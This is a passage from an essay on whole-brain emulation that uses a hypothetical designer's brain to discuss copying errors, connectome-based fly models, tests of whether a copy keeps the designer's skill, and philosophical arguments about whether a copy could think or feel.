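Errors smaller than the noise in each neuron can also add up to a large error in a judgement. Suppose 10,000 neurons register how comfortable a handle looks, and noise typically changes each one's firing by 1 spike a second. If the noise is independent, averaging the neurons reduces it to:

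1 ÷ √10,000 = 0.01 spikes per second

Now suppose the copy makes all these neurons slightly too excitable, so that each fires 0.1 spikes a second too often. That error is only a tenth of the noise in any one neuron, but it also raises the average by 0.1, which is ten times the noise left after averaging. Real neurons share some of their noise, so averaging removes less of it than in this example. The modellers would still need to apply the standard to groups of neurons and to finished decisions as well as to single cells.

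Some circuits have very little noise that could mask errors in a copy. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded neurons in mice that were feeling objects with their whiskers. More than 70 per cent of the spikes came within milliseconds-long windows after a touch. The responses varied less than random firing would, and often as little as is mathematically possible.

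Some activity that looks like noise may not be random. In *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory*, simulated neurons follow fixed rules but fire spikes that look random, even while the network sustains its own activity without outside noise. Modellers who measured such a network might overestimate its noise and tolerate errors in the copy that they should correct.

### Similar rhythms from different circuits

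Degeneracy makes a brain's parameters hard to infer, but it could also make copying easier, because more than one set of parameters would do the job. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, studied it in the fast rhythm of the lobster's stomach circuit. They reduced the circuit to three model neurons joined by seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to very strong, and used five or six versions of each neuron with different ion channels. Then they simulated every combination:

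5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits

They judged the results by comparing 15 features of each rhythm, such as the length of each burst of spikes, with recordings from 99 lobsters.

| What the circuit had to do | Circuits that did it | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fire bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Also keep all 15 features within the lobsters' normal range | 452,516 | 2.2% |

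The successful circuits included all 150 possible combinations of neurons. In one pair with very similar rhythms, every parameter that Prinz and colleagues compared differed at least threefold. They selected groups of circuits whose rhythms differed by less than 10 per cent on all 15 features, and within these groups most synapses still varied over their full range.

This suggests a copy of the designer might not need her exact parameters. But nearly 98 per cent of the circuits failed the stricter test, even though they all shared the same basic wiring plan. Prinz and colleagues conclude that a circuit's parameters have to suit one another, so modellers can't safely choose each one separately from its normal range. Some parameters also matter far more than others. One synapse was weak in 99.9 per cent of the successful circuits, as it is in real lobsters.

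The properties of the neurons seem especially important. Prinz and colleagues show five circuits with identical synapse strengths but different versions of the neurons. One has a normal rhythm, and the others have silent cells, irregular bursts, missed bursts or bursts in the wrong order. A later study of a similar model, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, found that the rhythm tolerates changes in synapse strength better than changes in the neurons' ion channels. This is a problem for brain emulation because a scan records synapses much better than ion channels.

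Real animals may not vary as much as the successful models do. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, criticise the evidence that they do and question whether searching a database of models is a suitable way to find out. Later measurements support at least part of the claim. Marder (2023), in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, reports that a given parameter typically varies two- to sixfold between animals, which is substantial but much less than the hundredfold range in the models.

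### Why average values can fail

Modellers who can't measure a parameter in the designer's brain might use the average from other people's brains. This can fail even if all the measurements are perfect.

A conductance measures how easily charge passes through one kind of ion channel in a neuron. Suppose a neuron works only if two of its conductances multiply to 9. One neuron with conductances of 1 and 9 and another with 9 and 1 would both work. Their averages are 5 and 5, which multiply to 25, so a model built from the averages wouldn't work. Values of 3 and 3 would work, but a modeller would need to know how the two conductances interact to choose them.

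In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* (2002), Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues found the same problem in a realistic model. They built 2,000 model neurons with random values for five conductances, and 164 of them fired one spike per burst. A new neuron with the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes per burst. They then built 500 more neurons with values fairly close to the average, and only 28 per cent of these fired one spike per burst.

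To fire a second spike, a neuron needs enough sodium conductance to start the spike and enough potassium conductance to reset itself beforehand. Nearly all the single-spike neurons therefore had a low value for one or both. Many of those with low sodium conductance had high potassium conductance, and vice versa, so averaging the values produced a neuron with enough of both to fire again.

Averaging often works, and in the same study it gave the right result for neurons that fire two or more spikes per burst. Golowasch and colleagues recommend measuring several conductances together in the same cell to show how they vary with one another. Saska and Nowotny explain in an abstract for the *25th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2016) that this is difficult because many of the drugs that block particular channels don't wash out fully. Researchers therefore often measure each type of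 channel in a different cell, so they can't see how the conductances vary together.

The designer's wiring would come from her own brain, so averaging wouldn't affect it. Her ion channels are more vulnerable, because modellers would probably estimate many of them from pooled data. An average value would erase what makes her different, and could also produce a neuron that wouldn't work in anyone's brain.

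### What happens to crabs when they warm up

Circuits that behave alike under normal conditions may respond differently to a disturbance. Marder's laboratory has studied this by warming the stomach circuit of the crab *Cancer borealis*, which lives in water whose temperature changes.

Heat is a severe test because it affects every protein in the circuit, and by different amounts. Many biological processes speed up by a factor of 1.5 to 4 for every 10 °C of warming. If one channel's factor is 2 and another's is 3, warming both by 16 °C makes the first about 3 times faster and the second nearly 6 times faster, which could ruin their timing.

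Even so, when the researchers warmed the circuit from 7 to 23 °C, the rhythm became faster but kept its pattern in almost all the crabs, despite their different parameters. At higher temperatures the rhythms broke down differently in each animal, as one would expect if their circuits differed.

The animals' past also mattered, since keeping crabs in warm water for three to four weeks made their rhythms more resistant to heat. In 2006 and 2016, the circuits had stopped working by 31 °C, but in 2012 and 2021, when the sea was warmer, they still had strong rhythms at that temperature. At 11 °C, the laboratory's usual setting, all these animals seemed normal. Marder calls such differences cryptic because they appear only when the circuit is under stress.

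Simulated neurons wouldn't overheat, but other things would disturb the designer's copy. A tight deadline might change the levels of its simulated neuromodulators, and an unfamiliar product would activate its neurons in new combinations.

*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that disturbances can expose differences between circuits that seem identical, which gives modellers a way to test their copies. Injecting current into one neuron of a rhythmic circuit, for example, shifts the timing of the others and reveals how strongly they connect. Prinz and colleagues also suggest that fewer of their successful models might survive if the circuits had to work under several neuromodulators. Modellers could test versions of the designer in a similar way and discard any that behave properly only when calm.

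### Why living brains tolerate so much

Despite all these ways to fail, brains can keep working through many small changes. The designer has lost some neurons over her career without forgetting how to design. Her synapses change too. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, spines in the adult brain can change within hours or days, although most remain stable for months. Her judgement lasts through whole projects while these changes happen, so it can't depend on every spine.

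Drugs are better evidence about copying errors, because they push many parts of the brain in the same direction. A glass of wine changes how certain receptors respond throughout the designer's brain, yet she can still tell a good handle from a bad one. She probably can't after a bottle. Her skill can evidently tolerate some widespread errors. The fly feeding model also lost little accuracy when Shiu and colleagues made all its synapses stronger or weaker. But nobody knows how the errors in a copy of the designer's brain would compare with the effects of a glass or a bottle.

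However, a living brain keeps correcting itself. *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions* (Grashow, Brookings and Marder, 2010) describes evidence that neurons adjust their ion channels and synapses to maintain a target level of activity. If a neuron that normally fires ten times a second loses some of its input and drops to five, it can gradually become more excitable until it returns to about ten. The designer's brain has had decades to adjust to its losses, but a copy would begin with all its errors at once and could never adjust to them if its synapses and channels were held constant.

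Modellers could add self-correction to the copy, which might rescue some neurons that would otherwise be silent or fire constantly. But they would need to know each neuron's target, because if they set it too high, the copy would keep adjusting towards the wrong value. A neuron can also regain its normal firing rate and still respond to the wrong handles. Prinz and colleagues left open whether adjustments in single neurons are enough to keep a whole circuit working, and *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* takes up the same question.

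The robustness of living brains is also limited evidence that a copy would tolerate errors. The crab's circuit copes with heat because its ancestors lived in water of varying temperature, and models with random combinations of parameters rarely cope as well. Human brains evolved to cope with fever, hunger and minor injury, but not with mistakes made by tracing software.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

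Random errors partly cancel one another, while systematic errors, which all go in the same direction, accumulate. If a neuron has N equally strong synapses and each has an error of typical size e, the total error is about:

- e × √N if the errors are random and independent;
- e × N if they all go the same way.

If a neuron has 10,000 synapses and the copy gets the strength of each wrong by 10 per cent, the neuron's total input changes by about 0.1 per cent when the errors are random, because most of them cancel out, but by the full 10 per cent when they all go in the same direction.

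A synapse that the software misses can be excitatory or inhibitory. A model neuron might have 8,000 excitatory synapses, each adding 1 unit of input, and 2,000 inhibitory synapses, each subtracting 4 units, so that excitation and inhibition balance at 8,000 units each. The software might miss 500 of these 10,000 synapses, or 5 per cent.

| Which synapses the software misses | Excitation | Inhibition | Net input |
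|---|---|---|---|
| 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory, as expected if it misses them at random | 7,600 | 7,600 | 0 |
| 500 inhibitory | 8,000 | 6,000 | +2,000 |

In the random case, chance would typically upset the balance by only about 44 units. The systematic error is about 45 times larger, and if it affected neurons throughout the cortex, the copy might have seizures. Both scans found 95 per cent of the synapses, so a single accuracy figure can't distinguish between the two cases.

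Real tracing errors are unlikely to be purely random. Long fibres are the hardest to trace, so connections between distant parts of the brain would be damaged more than local ones. The copy might keep the designer's visual areas almost intact but lose many of their links to the frontal areas that help her weigh options. One break in a traced fibre can also remove thousands of synapses at once.

A single correction can fix many systematic errors. If researchers know their software misses a quarter of a certain kind of inhibitory synapse, they can strengthen the rest to restore the balance, although this won't bring back the missed connections. They could measure the miss rate by retracing small samples with a more accurate method, and practise on tissue from other brains before they scan hers.

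## How to tell whether the copy has the skill

The employer can't judge from a count of scanning errors whether the finished copy designs well, so somebody has to test the copy itself. Watching it work may not be enough. Several simulated flies from 2026 suggest that a model can behave realistically for reasons that have little to do with the brain it imitates. If the copy sketches a kettle in the designer's style and complains about the factory as she did, her old colleagues will probably believe in it, but they should wait for stronger evidence.

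### A fly's body with a worm's brain

In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington describe how they gave a simulated fruit fly the brain of the worm *C. elegans* as a deliberately absurd example.

The fly's six legs have 42 actuators, which move the joints, and 148 sensors measure the angles of its legs and body and how fast those angles are changing. The researchers fed these measurements into the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch or chemicals. A separate artificial neural network, the decoder, turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. It learned by trial and error, with rewards for reproducing the recorded movements of real flies. Nothing else in the model learned, and the worm's 302 neurons kept the connections in its wiring diagram throughout.

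The combination of worm brain and fly body walked with the joint movements and leg coordination of a real fly. Yet worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and her colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing about either animal from the model. They think a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's brain, because the decoder did all the learning.

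They didn't test that last claim, and the reviewers for the journal *eLife* asked them to test it by shuffling the worm's connections or replacing them with random ones. One reviewer also doubted that the model was entirely meaningless. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically and flies step rhythmically, so the decoder may have used a rhythm that the worm's circuit really produces. Getting the decoder to produce a behaviour such as finding the way by sight might be much harder.

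The same reviewer asked how the researchers would have recognised a bad model if they hadn't built it to be bad. If they had used a fly's brain and connected the senses correctly, the walking would have looked just as good, and the paper gives no way to tell whether the brain was responsible. Another reviewer suggested counting the neurons the solution uses, guessing that a biologically meaningful one would need fewer.

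The designer's copy could have the same problem. Engineers might read its intended movements from its motor cortex and use a decoder to turn them into pen strokes. If they trained the decoder on her old sketches, it could learn to draw like her regardless of what the brain model was doing. They would do better to train it on a neutral task, such as moving a cursor to a target.

### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

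Two weeks before Brunton's team released its work, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, made a much bolder claim. It had connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated fly's body, and its chief executive announced the result in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). He said the simulated fly had "91% behavior accuracy", and Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes him calling it "a real uploaded animal".

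In Eon Systems' video, the simulated fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean virtual dust off itself, walks on and eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which the company published two days after the announcement, explains how this works. The brain is Shiu and colleagues' model of feeding and grooming, and the body is also an existing model.

| Behaviour | How Eon produces it |
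|---|---|
| Walking | A neuron called oDN1 sets the speed, and a controller trained to imitate real flies moves the legs |
| Turning | Two other neurons, DNa01 and DNa02, steer |
| Grooming | Virtual dust activates touch neurons on the antennae, which recruit the neurons that trigger grooming |
| Eating | Sugar activates taste neurons, and the motor neuron MN9 starts the feeding movement |
| Seeing | A second brain model predicts the activity of visual neurons, but this has little effect on what the fly does |
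| Escaping | Approaching objects activate escape neurons in the brain model, but the body doesn't respond yet |

A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and Eon's model uses only a handful of them. Its engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. They compare this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The company acknowledges that the model largely lacks learning, hormones and states such as hunger, and doesn't prove that wiring alone can produce a fly's full behaviour.

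The 91 per cent matches the share of correct predictions in Shiu and colleagues' earlier study, in which the brain had no body, so it probably isn't a measurement of the embodied fly.

The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports other neuroscientists' reactions. Srinivas Turaga, who helped build the fly vision models described earlier, said that any random network might produce a walking fly if attached to this body in the same way. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* calls for data as well as a video. One useful sign would have been the patch of activity that moves around a ring of neurons in a real fly's brain as the fly turns, tracking its direction. Carboncopies, a foundation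 that supports research on brain emulation, called for agreed definitions and criteria for success.

I think Turaga's objection is strong for the walking and weaker for the eating. A trained controller moves the legs, so realistic steps are little evidence about the brain model. But the path from sugar to MN9 runs through the fly's own wiring, and when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths in the brain model, MN9 almost always stopped responding to sugar. You can't tell from the video which behaviour depends on the wiring, so somebody has to alter the wiring and see what changes.

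### Flies that play video games

In September 2026, programmers began connecting a newer map, of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, to video games. Alex Wormuth's version plays the shooting game Doom. According to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026), each frame of the game stimulates 3,335 model neurons that detect brightness and 811 that detect colour. The activity then spreads through about 166,700 neurons, and the program converts the output into steps, turns and shots.

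When the Doom character gets hurt, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons. PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* explains that this changes almost 4,200 connections in the mushroom body, where real flies store learned associations. The idea is sensible, but Wormuth warns he has no evidence that the model learns to survive longer, and an earlier version failed his tests of simple conditioning. The character still dies after thousands of rounds, and in another demonstration Mario repeatedly jumps into a wall.

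In *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, Leong (2026) argues that such projects show that the map is useful in practice. Mineault is more sceptical after looking at the code he could find. He writes that most of the demonstrations don't run all the way from sensation through the brain to movement. The fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber looks the most skilled, but its creator says it trained too heavily on a single song. It makes little use of what it sees and can't play other songs.

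A new song is therefore a much better test than a good performance of the old one. The designer's employer should be equally suspicious of a copy that excels at designing kettles like those in its training data.

Simulated fly brains have also sorted email. Infobae's *Una copia digital del cerebro de una mosca ya juega Doom* (2026) reports that one reached about 80 per cent of the accuracy of a small conventional neural network. This suggests the wiring can carry useful information, but a model with shuffled wiring might have done equally well.

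### Does the real wiring help?

In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), researchers in Beijing trained three networks to control a simulated body. The first had a fly's real connections. The second had shuffled connections, so each neuron kept the same number of incoming and outgoing connections but had different partners. The third was a conventional network with more adjustable numbers than the fly network.

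The table shows how far each simulated fly strayed from the correct body angle, in degrees, after training. Lower numbers are better.

| Task | Real wiring, with synapse counts and signs | Real wiring, all connections equal | Shuffled wiring, all connections equal | Conventional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight at 2 cm/s | 4.96 | 4.91 | 7.84 | 6.76 |
| Walk straight at 3 cm/s | 5.57 | 5.90 | 7.77 | 7.18 |
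| Turn at 4 radians/s | 6.36 | 6.93 | 9.72 | 8.85 |
| Turn at 7 radians/s | 8.29 | 11.00 | 13.55 | 13.90 |

Jin and colleagues mainly compare the first column with the third, which makes the real wiring look 39 per cent better on the fastest turn. But the shuffled network had no synapse counts or signs, so the second column is the fairer comparison. The real wiring still does better there on every task, by 19 to 37 per cent.

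So a fly's wiring does help to control a fly's body, even though the worm's wiring was enough for realistic walking. But the network isn't an emulation, because each of its neurons holds 32 numbers instead of a voltage, and training adjusts the neurons' properties as well as the links to the body. Jin and colleagues also treat the signalling chemical glutamate as always excitatory, an assumption that badly damaged Shiu and colleagues' feeding model. Jin and colleagues' fly still walks well, perhaps because training can make up for mistakes in the model's biology.

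The comparison also can't show whether an individual fly's wiring matters. Shuffling destroys the organisation that all flies share, so the real wiring may perform better only because it has that organisation. To show that the designer's own wiring matters, researchers would need a second model based on another designer's brain, fitted in the same way and to the same amount of data. If both models drew equally well in her style, the style would have come from the fitting.

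### Models trained on what a person has said or made

A developer could train a language model on the designer's notes, emails and sketches without scanning the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a similar model, trained on diaries, to fail in new situations.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Joon Sung Park and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a language model can imitate a person from a long interview. An AI interviewer questioned 1,052 people for about two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and answered questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions themselves, twice, two weeks apart. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, the model matched participants' answers 85 per cent as well as the participants matched their own two weeks later.

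That figure is the share of answers the models matched divided by the share people repeated when asked again. If people repeated 80 per cent of their earlier answers, for instance, the models would have matched 0.85 × 80 = 68 per cent. This is impressive for two hours of conversation, but choosing an answer in a survey is very different from designing a handle.

A model of this kind could probably do part of the designer's job. It could produce variations on her existing kettles, rank sketches by how well they fit her past decisions, and answer a factory's routine questions. It should do worse when she didn't write down her reasons, or when the answer depends on how a foam mock-up feels to hold.

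I am less sure that it would fail on a new kind of product. A modern language model is trained on text from millions of people besides the designer, and it may be able to suggest a good armrest for a wheelchair even if she never designed one. But the suggestion would then draw more on those people's work than on hers. An employer who only wants good armrests could use the same model without her files.

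### Does it qualify, and how accurate is it?

Zanichelli and colleagues use the term "minimal brain emulation" for a model that meets their lowest standard for an emulation, however accurate it is. A summary on their website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), lists five requirements:

- it covers approximately all the neurons;
- an accurate map of the synapses constrains its connections;
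- it includes different types of cell;
- its neurons are at least as detailed as the single-point neurons in the fly feeding model;
- it runs on the timescale of spikes.

The brain inside Eon's fly comes close to meeting the definition. It has the wiring, the point neurons and the timing, but its neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit. Whether it covers enough of the brain depends on the version of the definition. The full report sets the threshold for a whole brain at 90 per cent of the neurons, while the website sets it at 95 per cent of the neurons and of the brain's volume. Shiu and colleagues' published model had 127,400 of a fly's roughly 140,000 neurons, or about 91 per cent. Shiu co-wrote the 2025 report and owns shares in Eon, which the website discloses.

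The minimum requirements for an emulation don't include plasticity or neuromodulators, so a copy of the designer whose synapses can't change could qualify and still forget her client's objections by the afternoon.

Zanichelli and colleagues rate a model's outputs separately on how complex its behaviour is, how much of a personality it has, whether it handles situations unlike those it was fitted to, and whether it can learn over seconds, days or years. A copy that does the designer's job would need high ratings for unfamiliar situations and for learning over at least days. They scored existing brain simulations on ten aspects, and none did well on all of them.

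### Tests of brain activity and behaviour

In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose two ways to test a copy. Both researchers work for Carboncopies and assume that emulation will succeed, so their paper is about how to judge copies, not whether anyone can make them.

Researchers would first check the model's activity. They could look at how often its neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, which neurons fire together, and how the network responds to a stimulus. These checks can catch technical faults. For example, if the program updates the neurons in time steps that are too long, many of them fire at the same moment for no biological reason. Running the model again with shorter steps would reveal the problem.

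Comparing brain activity would be a weak test of the designer's copy because nobody could record enough of her living brain. MRI recordings would help only a little, because the Digital Twin Brain matched such recordings fairly well even though its connections were guessed.

The other tests are psychological. Some measure memory, for example by having the subject spot when a letter matches the one shown three places earlier. Others measure planning, mental rotation, language or the ability to change strategy when the rules change. Linssen and Koene add tests of personal memories and of the person's professional field. The copy's scores should match the original's even where they are low, so if the designer has dyslexia, her copy should have it too.

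They also ask whether the tests are reliable and valid. A reliable test gives similar results when it is repeated or when its two halves are compared. A valid test predicts performance in the real world. A puzzle about rotating blocks may be very reliable and still predict poorly who can design a comfortable handle. They think researchers should test a copy soon after it starts, before its new life changes its goals and personality.

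There is no agreement on which tests to include or what score is good enough, and Linssen and Koene consider a comprehensive set necessary but not sufficient. The professional tests matter most to the employer.

### A test for the designer

Preparation has to begin while the designer is alive. Suppose she looks at 400 pairs of handles and picks the better one in each pair, then judges the same pairs again a month later. She won't always agree with herself. Later the copy judges them too, as does a colleague with similar training. The results might be:

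| Whose choices we compare with the designer's first set | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The designer, a month later | 82% |
| The copy | 78% |
| The colleague | 72% |
| Somebody guessing | 50% |

These numbers are invented. On the scale used for the interview models, the copy scores 78 ÷ 82, or 95 per cent, but the colleague scores 88 per cent, because trained designers agree about most handles. A better measure of whether the copy has the designer's particular judgement is how far it gets from the colleague's result to the designer's own, which is (78 − 72) ÷ (82 − 72), or 60 per cent.

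Four hundred pairs may also be too few. Chance could easily move each percentage by four points, so the copy might be as consistent as the designer or no closer to her than the colleague is. Testing 1,600 pairs would halve that uncertainty.

The copy may also remember the pairs. The comparison is still fair, because the designer had the same advantage in her second session. But the copy could partly be recalling answers instead of judging, so it should judge new handles too. Nobody will know what the designer would have chosen among these, so the employer could check the copy's choices against reports from people who have used the handles, including some with weak wrists.

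The copy then gets briefs for products she never worked on, such as a walking stick or a hospital drinking cup, with the same time and information she would have had. Success would show that the copy can do more than recombine her old kettle designs. It wouldn't show that the skill is hers, because another competent designer might also succeed. For comparison, the same briefs should go to a colleague, a language model trained on her portfolio and, if one exists, a copy of another designer's brain.

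In a blind test, experienced designers and likely customers compare the copy's designs with the original designer's without knowing who made each one. All the designs should be in the same format, since a familiar pencil line could reveal who drew it. One group picks the better design and another guesses which is most like her work, because a copy could keep her style and lose her judgement. Before the scan, she should complete some unfamiliar briefs, on ordinary days as well as good ones, so that the judges don't compare the copy only with her best work, such as the kettles that sold well.

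Blind judging rules out favouritism, but it needs many comparisons. If the copy and the designer were equally good, the copy would win about half of them. In 100 independent comparisons it could easily win anywhere from 40 to 60 by luck, so a slightly worse copy would often pass. About 400 would narrow the range to 45 to 55 per cent. Ten judges looking at the same two cups don't count as ten independent comparisons.

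**Criticism.** Halfway through a brief, an actor playing the client raises several objections, some sound and some mistaken. A good designer fixes the real problems and defends the right decisions. Recordings of the original designer in similar meetings would show how often she gave way, for comparison with the copy. A copy that simply agrees with whoever spoke last would fail this test. The actor can also return the next morning and ask about the changes. If the copy remembers them without notes, its memories last at least overnight.

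The testers give the copy two weeks to learn unfamiliar drawing software and compare its progress with records of how she learned a similar program. A copy with frozen synapses would start again every day. One with faulty learning rules might improve far too slowly, or it might learn the software but lose some of its skill with kettles. The testers should repeat the handle test at the end to check for that loss.

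**Unrecorded memories.** A former colleague asks the copy about something they should both remember but nobody wrote down, such as the abandoned hinge. Several correct and specific answers would rule out a model trained only on her files, provided nobody had told the copy the details. They would be much weaker evidence that the copy has her skill.

While the person is alive, researchers measure how their choices change when they are short of sleep, working in dim light or slightly drunk. The researchers record which mistakes they expect from the copy, then make equivalent changes to its simulated body, surroundings or brain chemistry without telling it. A copy that reaches the right choices by a different process would probably make different mistakes. A mismatch would be harder to interpret than a match, because the researchers might have simulated the changes incorrectly.

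An employer who only wants more kettles can skip the last two tests. A model that passes the others does the designer's job, which is level 6a on the 2008 ladder, even if its inner workings are nothing like hers. The disturbance test is worth running when the employer wants to rely on the copy for untested work, because it checks how the copy reaches its decisions.

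## Whether a running copy would think, feel and have interests

Some philosophers and scientists think that no computer could have the designer's skill, however good the scan. If they are right, the employer would be wasting money on the copy. Others accept that a copy might do her job perfectly and deny only that it would understand or feel anything. If only this second group is right, the copy would design kettles as good as hers, and switching it off would not wrong it.

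### Could any computer have the skill?

The argument that one could has four steps:

1. Everything the designer's brain does while she works is physical.
2. A computer can calculate the physical processes that affect what she does, as closely as necessary.
3. A computer with the right data and enough memory and time could therefore reproduce that activity.
4. Her skill depends on nothing except that activity.

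People who believe that an immaterial soul moves the body deny that the activity is all physical. If they were right, some of the designer's neurons should fire when nothing in their inputs or chemistry explains it, and nobody has found any that do. However, Sandberg and Bostrom note that on some non-physical theories of the mind, mental properties could still appear in an emulation.

The claim about calculation relies on the physical Church-Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can compute anything a physical system can. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows fixed rules and never runs out of memory. The thesis fits known physics, but nobody has proved it, and it doesn't cover how fast the computation would run. Sandberg and Bostrom need only the weaker assumption that any uncomputable processes in the brain make no relevant difference to behaviour.

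In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argues that the brain uses physics no computer can reproduce. He starts from a theorem by Kurt Gödel, who showed that for any consistent set of formal rules that covers basic arithmetic, one can construct a true statement about numbers that those rules can't prove. Penrose supposes, for the sake of argument, that a mathematician's reasoning follows some such set of rules, which a computer could run. The rules can't prove their Gödel statement, but he thinks the mathematician can see that it is true, so he concludes that her reasoning doesn't follow those rules. He proposes that the physics involved belongs to an undiscovered theory of quantum gravity and acts in tiny protein tubes inside neurons.

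The usual reply is that the mathematician can't see as much as Penrose thinks. The Gödel statement is true only if the rules are consistent, and she may have no way to know whether rules complicated enough to describe her own brain are consistent. People also contradict themselves, so their rules may not be consistent.

Ordinary quantum effects would be a smaller problem. Sandberg and Bostrom think that even if the mind depends on these effects, a simulation of every particle in the brain would plausibly work, although quantum physics might prevent a scan from measuring everything the simulation needs.

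Even if Penrose is right about the brain, a computer might still match the designer's work. She will answer a finite number of briefs in her life, and a computer can store any finite list of questions and answers. Nobody could write that list in advance, but it shows that uncomputable physics would rule out only an emulation, which works the way her brain does, and not a simulation that reaches similar designs by other means. Choosing a handle also doesn't seem to require the kind of insight Penrose attributes to mathematicians.

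Shores (2011) raises a different doubt about computers in *Misbehaving Machines*. He cites research suggesting that the brain's continuously varying signals and its noise matter more than Sandberg and Bostrom assume, and he expects even a good copy to develop differently from the original. That would worry someone who hoped to survive as the copy, but an employer should mind less, because the designer would also have changed over the same years, and two designers can disagree and both be good.

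The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus questioned whether brain activity of the right form is all that skill requires. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that experts don't work by applying rules. A beginner designing a kettle might follow a rule about the minimum thickness of a handle, but an expert sees what this kettle needs, because she has a body, wants things and grew up among other people who use kettles. Dreyfus was mainly attacking programs that tried to capture such knowledge in written rules. Emulating the designer doesn't require writing down her rules, so much of his criticism doesn't apply. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart called neural networks more promising, but still doubted that a network without human needs, emotions and a humanlike body would see situations as people do.

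Writers on embodied cognition go further and argue that some thinking happens outside the head. The designer works out a curve by drawing it and looking at the result. She judges weight with her wrist, and when she is unsure about a mould she phones a toolmaker. If all this is part of her skill, then her skill doesn't depend only on her brain. The argument still works if it claims instead that her skill depends only on physical things, because wrists, pencils and toolmakers are physical too. The employer can simulate some of them and give the copy access to the rest, although this makes the copy more expensive.

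### Searle's room and the simulated storm

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the symbols, copies the symbols the book prescribes, and passes back answers that a native speaker would accept. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can't by itself produce understanding.

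Critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, and that he would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. This doesn't settle the matter, because a critic can say that the memorised program understands things the man doesn't.

Searle also considered a program that simulates every neuron of a Chinese speaker, which is close to a brain emulation. He replaced the computer with a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and had the man open and close valves to produce the right answer. Searle thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together would understand Chinese. He thought they reproduced the pattern of the brain's activity without its causal powers, meaning whatever it is about neurons that produces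 a mind. He allowed that a machine made of something else might have those powers, but said it couldn't get them just by running a program.

In all these examples the answers are correct. Searle's argument therefore gives the employer no reason to expect worse designs.

He also pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Getting wet takes actual water, but a simulated calculator gives the right sum, and a simulated designer's drawing is a real drawing that the factory can use to make a mould. Some jobs do require feelings. A grieving client who wants sympathy from somebody who feels it would get only words from a copy without feelings, but little of the designer's work requires that kind of sympathy.

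### The same behaviour with nothing felt

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, is a more precise attempt to explain how a copy could behave like the designer and feel nothing. It ties consciousness to how the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to a computer that simulates another system. It concludes that a digital computer could reproduce a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating their neurons, without reproducing their experience.

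This follows because the theory concerns the hardware, not the program. In the designer's brain, each neuron acts directly on many others. In a computer, a simulated neuron is a set of numbers in memory, which have no effect until a processor fetches and updates them. The transistors would affect one another in much the same way if the machine were calculating the employer's payroll. A machine built from physical units connected like her neurons might be conscious according to the theory, even though it designed exactly the same kettles as the simulation.

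The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calculated that, under integrated information theory, a large enough grid of simple logic gates would count as more conscious than a person, even if it did nothing intelligent. He took this as a refutation of the theory, but Giulio Tononi, who proposed it, accepted that such a grid would be conscious.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth draws another reason for doubt from biological naturalism, which *Consciousness and AI* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as the view that consciousness requires living, organic material. On that view, a copy in any computer would feel nothing, however it was wired.

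### Replacing the designer's neurons one at a time

The best-known argument that a copy would be conscious comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. His argument, applied to the designer looking at a bright red kettle, runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a brain made of chips, organised exactly like hers, would feel nothing.
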